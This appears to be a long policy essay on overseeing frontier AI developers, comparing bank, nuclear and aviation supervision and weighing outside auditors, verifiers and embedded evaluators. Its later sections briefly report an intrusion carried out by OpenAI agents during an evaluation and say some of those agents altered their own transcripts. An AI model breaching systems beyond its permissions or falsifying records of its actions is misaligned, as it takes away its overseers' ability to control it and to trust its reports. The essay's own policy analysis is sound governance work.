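Officials have supervised banks and nuclear plants closely for decades. In aviation, the US regulator has delegated much of its checking to the manufacturers' own employees. Regulators in any of these industries can fail to prevent an accident because they lack information, don't understand the information they have, or don't act on it in time. Access mainly helps with missing information, so the case for supervising AI developers depends partly on which of these failures is most common.

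### What extra attention did for banks

Comparing closely supervised banks with the rest gives a misleading estimate of what supervision achieves, because supervisors spend more time on banks that already look risky. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using the way the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides supervision among its twelve regional Reserve Banks. Each supervises the bank holding companies based in its district. The district boundaries date from a 1913 law and have hardly changed, although the banking industry has. In 2014 the largest holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A $20 billion bank would therefore be among the most important in St Louis but unremarkable in New York.

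Records of supervisors' hours from 2006 to 2014 confirmed that this matters. The top banks in each district (the five largest, plus any close in size to the fifth) received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and safety rating would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched these banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. If the matches were good, the main remaining difference was how much attention supervisors gave them.

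The top-ranked banks, which supervisors watched closely, had 15% to 25% fewer non-performing loans, meaning loans that borrowers were not repaying as agreed. If 4% of loans at an ordinary bank were non-performing, the figure at a closely watched bank would be 3% to 3.4%. The difference was larger in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility. The closely watched banks were no less profitable and did not grow noticeably more slowly, which is some evidence against the fear that supervision stifles business.

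The study has several limits:

- Large banks rarely fail, so it measured ordinary signs of risk instead of failures.
- The very largest banks, which most resemble frontier AI developers in importance, dropped out because they had no counterparts to match.
- It compared more supervision with less, and can't show what would happen without any.
- It can't identify which of the supervisors' actions helped.
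- Top-ranked banks may differ in ways the matching missed, such as facing weaker local competition.

Hirtle and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results, in which banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed. So there is decent evidence that supervision reduces everyday risk in banking, but much less evidence that it prevents disasters.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day.

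The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct seven weeks later. It blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but admitted that its supervisors had failed to act forcefully enough. The chapter on supervision by risk area, the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, shows how much they had known:

| Date | What supervisors found or did |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Saw in three annual examinations that SVB was breaching its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk, but made no formal finding about it |
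| November 2021 | Made six formal findings about the bank's ability to raise cash in an emergency |
| May 2022 | Made three more, about the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Cut the bank's governance rating to "Deficient-1" |
| November 2022 | Found its interest-rate simulations unreliable and planned another downgrade |
| 10 March 2023 | Had not yet issued that downgrade when the bank closed |

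Supervisors had the information but underestimated its importance. They rated SVB's liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) as strong for years, partly because standard measures made its securities look easy to sell. A single examiner would cover interest-rate risk, the investment portfolio and sometimes two other subjects in two or three weeks. The team planned a full examination of interest-rate risk for 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023, and the bank failed before it could take place.

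Supervisors were also slow to act on what they did understand. The team that took over in 2021 hesitated to downgrade SVB, which colleagues had rated satisfactory a few months earlier. Staff told the Federal Reserve reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, although no formal policy required it. Supervisors told SVB in 2021 that an enforcement agreement on its computer systems was coming, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

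When SVB closed, it had 31 open findings, excluding a few on consumer protection. About half concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, and only one was specifically about interest-rate risk. This supports the argument of a witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had drifted into something like management consulting and needed to be redirected towards the risks that can cause a bank to fail. An AI supervisor could make the same mistake by sending a company thirty reasonable requests about documentation and giving no more priority to the one about a model reaching the internet.

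A second review reached a similar conclusion about SVB's supervisors but gave different reasons. The Federal Reserve hired a consultancy, Starling, to conduct it, and announced the preliminary findings in September 2026 without releasing the full report. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. It blamed their delay in acting on confusion over who had authority to decide and a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which staff felt safer doing nothing unless they were certain. It rejected the earlier review's claim that looser rules after 2018 had contributed.

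Democratic senators had already questioned Starling's independence in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), because of the firm's ties to Randal Quarles, the official who oversaw those looser rules. The first review wasn't fully independent either, since Federal Reserve staff wrote it. But the two reviews differ in political leaning and both found that supervisors acted too late on information available to them, so that finding is fairly reliable.

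American regulators have since made it harder for examiners to act on some kinds of evidence. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* describes an August 2026 rule from two other banking agencies. Their examiners can now demand a correction only if a practice could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or if the bank has broken a law. The rule should reduce trivial findings. SVB's interest-rate risk would probably have met the test, but examiners might have struggled to justify the findings about its board. The Federal Reserve (2025) also changed its ratings so that a large bank with one "Deficient-1" rating can still count as well managed. Under that change, SVB's August 2022 governance rating would not have made it lose that status.

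### Inspectors at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s, and each site has traditionally had at least two. Few regulators have had better access. The inspectors have offices on site, can go almost anywhere without notice, watch maintenance, read the plant's problem reports and attend its meetings.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the pressure, which it was not designed to do. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its emergency systems.

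The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors had known about two signs of the leak, boric acid deposits on the vessel lid and air monitors that kept clogging with the same material. They didn't realise that these could point to serious corrosion, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have. NRC officials told the auditors that fuller reporting would have made no difference, because the agency did not then regard boric acid corrosion as an immediate danger. The NRC's own task force concluded in 2002 that the damage had been preventable, and that the agency and the industry had failed to follow up on years of experience with such leaks at other plants.

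The NRC also had a late chance to find the damage. In August 2001, after cracks turned up elsewhere, it asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for its planned refuelling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of a problem before it would shut a plant, although the legal test was only whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman disputed his conclusions.

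The NRC also lacked some information. The owner later admitted, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, that employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001 about how well they had inspected the lid in earlier years. Inspectors with offices at the plant could have checked this, but they would have needed a reason to doubt it.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it lets manufacturers do much of the work. At Boeing, selected employees examined designs and approved test results on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

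Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. The original version worked only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and gave it much more power to move the tail, but it still relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

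The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not know about it. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

A 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee found that some of the most important evidence never reached the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In an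 internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents in this role reported signs of undue pressure.

After the first crash, the FAA had more information. It warned pilots how to respond to the fault, and in December 2018 its staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened three months after the estimate.

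### Which failures access can fix

| Case | Information missing | Information not understood | Information not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Little that mattered | Supervisors rated liquidity as strong because standard measures looked good | Sixteen months passed between the first liquidity findings and the collapse |
| Davis-Besse | The owner misled the NRC about past inspections | Inspectors saw deposits and clogged monitors but not what they meant | The NRC allowed more operating time without an inspection |
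| 737 MAX | Boeing's slow-reaction test never reached the FAA | Staff who knew of the MCAS change did not alert the right colleagues | The aircraft flew on after the FAA's own crash estimate |

Better access would have helped most with the 737 MAX. An FAA engineer who read Boeing's simulator results would probably have asked what happens when a pilot takes ten seconds to respond. At SVB, more access would have helped very little, because supervisors already had the reports that showed the bank breaching its limits. Davis-Besse is in between, since inspectors could examine the reactor vessel lid during shutdowns but needed to know that the rust mattered.

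These cases overstate how badly supervision works, because officials investigate accidents but rarely investigate the ones that supervisors prevented. If a bank sells its risky bonds after an examiner complains, for example, there is no inquiry. The study of supervisory hours is useful because it includes the banks where nothing went wrong.

Failures to act are the hardest to fix with more staff or better documents. SVB's supervisors and the NRC both waited for more proof, and waiting was the safer choice for the officials involved. A supervisor who closes a sound plant faces complaints, while one who leaves a dangerous plant open will probably face no consequences, because most dangerous plants don't fail in a given year. Legislators could change this by attaching automatic consequences to delay. For instance, a company that hasn't fixed a serious finding within six months might have to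 stop expanding the activity concerned unless a named official signs a waiver. SVB's liquidity findings would have triggered such a rule in May 2022, ten months before the collapse. The bank might still have failed, but a named official would have had to approve any further expansion.

### Capture

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees. It can be material, when rewards such as the prospect of a well-paid job at a supervised company influence officials, or cultural, when daily contact with the firms' staff leads officials to share their outlook. Supervision is more vulnerable to both than fixed rules are, because supervisors have discretion and do much of their work confidentially.

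The evidence for material capture is mixed. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of bank regulators and found that more left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If officials went easy on banks to earn jobs there, more should leave when enforcement is lax. Banks may want people who understand strict rules. The same economists and Sumit Agarwal studied banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn. Federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors, but the researchers found no sign that job prospects explained the states' leniency. Concern for the local economy seemed to matter more.

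Regulators can also compete for firms. Hirtle and colleagues cite a study that found that banks switching between state and national charters typically got a better rating from their new supervisor. The same could happen if AI developers could choose between, say, a state and a federal regulator, or between several licensed private bodies.

Cultural capture is harder to measure, and the best evidence comes from insiders. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Staff told him about colleagues who deferred to the banks and watered down their concerns to reach agreement. One said they had seen capture set in within weeks of starting the job.

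If close contact generally made supervisors lenient, though, banks that received more of their time should have taken more risk. Hirtle and colleagues considered this and found that those banks took less. This counts against the strongest version of the capture worry, at least for mid-sized banks. The comparison did not include the largest banks, where supervisors work with the same people for years.

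Companies can also put pressure on examiners through the examiners' political superiors. Members of the Senate Banking Committee have asked Michelle Bowman, who heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, about unproven reports that she pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained to her. An examiner who believed the reports would have a reason to be lenient even without a job offer or any fondness for bankers. The same could happen in AI, where executives of the largest developers can reach the president by phone.

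### Remedies and what they cost

Wills collects remedies for capture from banking and nuclear power. Each has a drawback, and some would be more serious for AI:

| Remedy | How it should help | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Move supervisors to another company at least every five years | Limits loyalty and brings in fresh eyes | Loses hard-won knowledge of the company |
| Bar supervisors from working for a company they oversaw for several years | Removes the reward for leniency | Makes it harder to recruit people whom developers would pay far more |
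| Examine the same issue at several companies at once | Makes a lenient judgement stand out | Works less well if every company has the same weakness |
| Have outsiders review the supervisors' work | Gives supervisors someone to answer to | Reviewers may be lenient too, or have ties of their own |
| Give two agencies overlapping duties | A company has to win over both | Each may wait for the other to act |

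The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at a site, and US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving before they can take a job at a bank they examined. That wait is probably too short to deter an examiner who is offered a large salary. For AI, rotating supervisors every five years looks too slow, since one assigned to a developer in 2021 would have started before ChatGPT existed.

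SVB's record is discouraging about two safeguards, reviewing supervisors' work and having a second supervisor. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington reviewed the San Francisco Fed's supervision every year, and from 2019 to 2022 rated it "Strong" or "Effective". Board staff praised the SVB team in 2022 for "superior ability", according to the Federal Reserve review. The state of California also supervised SVB but didn't force a remedy in time either.

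Remedies for regulatory capture can make supervision even slower. More reviewers and overlapping agencies make it harder for a company to win everyone over, but they also require more people to agree before anything happens. The Federal Reserve is now moving in the other direction. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that the Fed will reorganise supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader, because committees had delayed action and obscured responsibility. A single leader can act faster, but companies then have only one person to influence. An AI regulator could perhaps get some of the benefits of both approaches by letting one official order a short pause and having outsiders review the decision afterwards.

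### Where AI differs

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was exceeding its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk, which gave its supervisors an unusually clear case for acting. AI supervisors have no comparable measure, so they would more often be unsure, and officials who are unsure have tended to wait. Such measures can also be misleading. After one breach, SVB changed the assumptions in its model, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it.

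AI also changes faster. Sixteen months after their first liquidity findings, SVB's supervisors had still not finished downgrading the bank. At AISI's February 2026 rate, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow more than tenfold in that time. The corrosion at Davis-Besse developed over years, and the first 737 MAX crash came more than two years after Boeing expanded MCAS. The Hugging Face intrusion came only two weeks after OpenAI's June alert. An AI supervisor as slow as the Federal Reserve was with SVB would often be deciding about a model that the company had already replaced.

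Older industries also have long accident records. NRC staff could have recognised the deposits at Davis-Besse because other plants had leaked before, and aviation regulators can draw on decades of crash investigations. AI has a handful of well-documented incidents, most of them from 2026. The study of supervisory hours needed many similar banks and nine years of records. Nobody could repeat it with about five frontier developers, so governments would have to judge AI supervision largely without statistics.

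AI regulators have fewer ways than bank or aviation regulators to limit the damage once something goes wrong. The US government guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits within days of its collapse, and regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX soon after its second crash, but no agency can recall model weights that a thief has copied.

AI supervisors would find it easier to investigate a problem than nuclear inspectors do. They can run an exact copy of a model a thousand times, then change one condition and run it again, whereas an NRC inspector couldn't corrode a second reactor to find out what the deposits meant. Developers' systems also record far more of what their models do than a power plant records about its pipes, and software can search those records in hours. These advantages would help officials who already suspect something, but the inspectors at Davis-Besse,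 who could have asked for a closer look at the vessel lid, had no idea there was a hole in it.

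## Outside auditors as a substitute for direct government access

To supervise frontier developers directly, governments would have to hire people whom developers can pay far more. One new American law and several proposals avoid much of this hiring by having a private auditor, rather than the government, inspect the company's test results, logs and internal decisions and report its conclusions to the government. Boeing's employees did a similar job for the FAA, but AI auditors would work for an organisation separate from the developer.

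How much officials learn from outside auditors depends on who licenses the auditors, who picks and pays them, what they may inspect and what they have to report. Whether the audits prevent any harm also depends on who can act on the problems they find.

### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, or whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model with 50 questions about biological weapons before release. A compliance auditor would confirm that the company asked the questions. An adequacy auditor would ask whether 50 questions could reveal the danger, and why the company doesn't test models it uses only in-house.

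Illinois has chosen compliance audits with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) will require every large developer to hire an auditor once a year. The developer picks and pays the auditor, which needs no licence but must show that it is competent. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

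In Illinois, the auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either office asks to see the report itself, it still gets a redacted version. An auditor could therefore read about a serious security weakness that no state official sees. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

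The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require both kinds of audit. A "large" developer would hire an auditor to check compliance, much as in Illinois. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the developer's framework and practices are adequate. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and its report would have to describe any important limits on what it saw. Its review would also cover models the company uses only internally.

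The bill defines adequacy as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves a largely political judgement to a private firm. A model might speed up cancer research while slightly increasing the risk of a pandemic, and engineers have no special expertise in weighing one against the other. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would let private firms check compliance but would never let them judge adequacy. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the government set minimum standards for frameworks and decide whether each one meets them.

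King, who supports the FRONTIER Act, points out that its thresholds also leave gaps. A research company that had spent well over $10 billion but earned nothing would not count as "very large". Officials could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, so a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power might escape the law altogether.

### How a warning would reach officials

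Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would send a full report at least every six months to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Both would receive it at the same time, so the company couldn't negotiate over the wording first. The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to fix, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. By day 30, the Under Secretary would have the company's account and the verifier's opinion of it. The bill doesn't require the company to carry out the recommendations, though the Commerce Department's regulations could.

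Because AI can change a lot in six months, the verifier would also have to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. That deadline would have been short enough to be useful in the Hugging Face case. If a verifier had read about OpenAI's security alert on 27 June 2026 and changed its mind that day, its report would have been due by 4 July, a week before the intrusion began, and OpenAI's reply by 11 July.

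Officials would have known in time but probably couldn't have stopped the evaluation. A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's release, development or internal use. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order expires after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and nothing known on 4 July pointed to that. The Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment, but that would have taken time.

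### The designs side by side

California legislators proposed two other designs in 2025. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and an early version would have given certified developers a defence in injury lawsuits. That defence would attract developers, but it would also give them a reason to look for the easiest certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct, but no developer would have to hire an auditor.

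Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill in the autumn of 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would have outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly review each developer and its models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for annual compliance audits and periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI, the government's testing centre, has certified. The assessors would look at internal deployments, security and progress towards AI that improves itself, and CAISI would get their findings. CAISI would eventually also test the most capable models before release, but could only recommend changes.

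| Design | What the auditor examines | Who picks the auditor | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Materials reasonably needed to check compliance | Developer | The audit rules give nobody this power |
| California SB 813 | Models whose developers seek certification | Developer, from designated bodies | Nobody, though a model could lose its certificate |
| FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records, staff and systems, for very large developers | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
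| Anthropic's draft | The developer and its models, at regular reviews | Evaluators must register with the Commerce Department | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Compliance and controls; separately, internal models and security | Developer, for compliance audits; assessors need CAISI certification | CAISI cannot block a release |
| ARI's plan | Models and safety practices, in each area of risk | Government does the work first; later the developer picks one verifier and the government another | Senior officials, for 72 hours unless they ask a court for longer |

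The designs differ less in how much access they give than in what happens after an assessment. A FRONTIER Act verifier could see nearly as much as one of Wills's supervisors, but under the Act officials would have few options between asking for another assessment and issuing an emergency order. ARI's plan partly fills this gap by writing the conditions for stopping into each company's framework. If the company and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would halt until they agreed.

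The FRONTIER Act would also override new state rules on auditing, including those in Illinois. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan was reworking it in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting and require audits of how much companies use AI to build new models. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes.

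### The audit experiment in Gujarat

In every plan except ARI's, the developer largely controls who audits it. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. The more polluting factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and sent the readings to the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tried a different system at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. These factories were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of these factories. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more. The other factories kept hiring and paying their own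 auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors made them up to show compliance. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on the factories that didn't pay them, so their honesty seems to have depended more on who paid them than on their character.

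The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose if the regulator learned their true emissions.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from central payment or repeat measurements. It is still evidence against relying on the Illinois safeguards alone. Even if auditors' fees can't depend on what they find, they know the developer can hire someone more agreeable next year.

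### A market with five clients

An auditor in Gujarat who upset one factory could find another client among hundreds. American verifiers might have about five developers as potential clients, and a verifier that serves two of them loses half its income if either drops it.

ARI would pass all fees through a fund run by the regulator, which copies an important part of the Gujarat reform. It would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer, but a cap would sharply limit competition in such a small market. Suppose each of five developers hires one verifier, all pay the same fee and the verifiers have no other business. A 50% cap means each verifier needs at least two clients, so the market can support at most two verifiers, while a 25% cap means each needs at least four clients, so the market can support only one.

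Specialisation could make verifiers less dependent on any one developer for income. ARI would accredit verifiers separately for each of five areas of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. If one firm examined cyber risk at all five developers, another examined biological and chemical weapons risk, and so on, five firms could each get 20% of their income from each developer. But each firm would have a monopoly in its area. In ARI's final phase, two verifiers would examine each area, which could support ten firms and let officials compare their findings. ARI wants any marked difference between two assessments to trigger a review.

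Random assignment would also be less effective in a small market. With only three qualified verifiers, a developer would soon have worked with all of them, and each would know it would be assigned to that developer again. The verifiers would still have less to fear than if the developer could fire them.

Regulators can check some parts of an AI audit by repeating the auditor's measurements, but not others. Officials can rerun a test on an exact copy of a model, which is easier than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, and can check whether a log the auditor cites exists. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. But nobody can measure whether a safety framework is adequate. Two honest verifiers could disagree about it, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether a verifier had been lenient or just held a different opinion.

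The fall in pollution depended on a regulator that could punish the worst factories. Illinois has penalties too, but they are small for a large developer. OpenAI's blueprint calls for enforceable consequences for companies that break the safety rules, but a developer that followed the rules could still release a model after an alarming CAISI evaluation.

### Levels of assurance

An "independent audit" could mean a week spent reading company documents or a year inside the company. Brundage, who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such audits. At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and takes much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, checking is continuous, and the methods are meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

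They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top two levels need methods that don't fully exist yet. Davis-Besse's owner misled the NRC, and some of OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts. An auditor at the lower levels might well miss either kind of deception, so the recommendations are fairly modest.

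The levels would mainly help readers of the report. An official who knows that an audit reached only the first level can read "no significant problems" as covering only what the company chose to show. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but the field has few so far, and the law sets no level. The FRONTIER Act doesn't set one either, but it would let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a level. The White House Accord asks for an external auditor or evaluator but also sets no level.

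### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, and Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

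Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, which draws on Politico, adds that evaluators have published reports on progress at the company. A few weeks of work is too little to show whether the evaluators would report something that embarrassed Anthropic.

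Embedded evaluators should learn things that an annual auditor can't. METR and Redwood Research came to OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion and reconstructed what the agents had done. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI on 27 June might have heard the on-call staff discuss whether to stop the evaluation, and could have asked why they thought it was safe. Embedded evaluators might also notice things that are never written down, such as an engineer who has stopped raising objections.

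Evaluators who work inside an AI company are more exposed to pressure than other auditors. They work alongside the people they review, and while the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it whenever it likes. Bank supervisors also work closely with the people they review, but a bank can't remove them. Evaluators who find something alarming may also have no right to tell a regulator unless their agreement with the company allows it.

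Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a piece of conservative commentary, argues that Anthropic, its founders and its investors in effect control the organisations likely to do the evaluating. That seems overstated, because some of these organisations have published findings unfavourable to developers. But the field is small, many of its people have worked for one another or share funders, and METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry, and a strict reading could exclude many of the people who know how to do the job.

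### Amodei's legislative outline

On 30 November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, as one of five principles for legislation. The others cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and the overall pace of frontier development. Besides checking compliance, the evaluators would independently judge whether a company's safety practices and risk controls were adequate.

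Under the testing principle that Hot Air summarises, government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would also try to steal the company's model weights and technical secrets, to see how well it protects them. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could follow a set administrative process to block a model's release, its internal use or even its training.

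This would give officials much more power than Anthropic's draft bill. Amodei, the company's chief executive, had already said in June that mandatory tests should replace the voluntary ones in Trump's executive order, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He argued for strong powers in June and November, but between those months Anthropic's lobbyists promoted a bill that left out most of those powers.

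Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, agrees with many of the proposals but thinks people should judge Anthropic by what it lobbies for. In comments quoted by Common Dreams, he predicts that the company will keep opposing strong legislation and suggests how it could prove him wrong. Someone should write the bill that Amodei's essay describes, he says, and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it. This is a fair test, and the new Congress will probably provide an opportunity for it. In the company's favour, Amodei says it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which will have involved some sacrifice.

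Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, object to the whole approach. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval might let companies carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to adequacy audits, since a verifier that can't measure the danger may still have to give an opinion. It has less force against compliance audits, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran its tests and responded to its security alerts without knowing how dangerous the next model will be.

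### Private expertise and government knowledge

The main arguments for private verifiers are their expertise and adaptability. King expects a market to attract former engineers from AI companies, people from the insurance industry and staff from the government safety institutes. Verifiers could also change their methods without waiting for Congress. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, likes that the FRONTIER Act sets one standard and lets licensed organisations compete over how to check compliance. State Representative Daniel Didech, defending the audit rule in Illinois, cited small specialist firms and the large accounting firms as evidence that there would be enough auditors.

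Competition among verifiers could also work badly. King is right that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent, but a developer may also not want one known for finding problems. The main counterweight in the FRONTIER Act is that a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the weakness and the company had ignored its advice. That is a good incentive if somebody discovers the failure, but when catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier could go years without being caught.

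The bill weakens another incentive by protecting licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. ARI objects that a verifier should not have this protection once the public depends on its work, though it would allow some while government examiners still check the same things. Without any protection, few firms might enter the market, since one claim could bankrupt them. But a firm worth $50 million can't pay a $1 billion claim anyway, so a cap on damages would keep most of the deterrent without keeping every firm out of the market.

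Private verification may not be faster to set up either. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier, counted from when the Commerce Department licenses the first one with room for clients. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. ARI's plan would work even if no healthy market for verifiers ever developed:

| Phase | Who examines a developer in each area of risk |
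|---|---|
| One | Government examiners only |
| Two | Government examiners and one accredited verifier, which the developer picks |
| Three | Two accredited verifiers, one picked by the developer and one by the government |

An area would move to the next phase only when officials certify that enough accredited verifiers exist. Even in the third phase, the government would carry out some examinations in every area. ARI expects that the government can keep the necessary expertise but will have too few staff as the number of developers and models grows, so the government would bring in private firms mostly to handle the volume.

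The order matters because officials who have never examined a developer will have trouble using an auditor's report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could receive a 72-hour warning about a model that nobody in the department had tested. The Secretary would have to decide whether to shut down a product worth billions based on a private firm's judgment, over the objections of a company that knows the model far better. The FAA was in a similar position with MCAS after leaving much of the work to Boeing's employees. If government examiners had worked on earlier versions of the model, they could at least tell the Secretary which of the company's objections to take seriously.

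## Security, trade secrets and legal limits on government access

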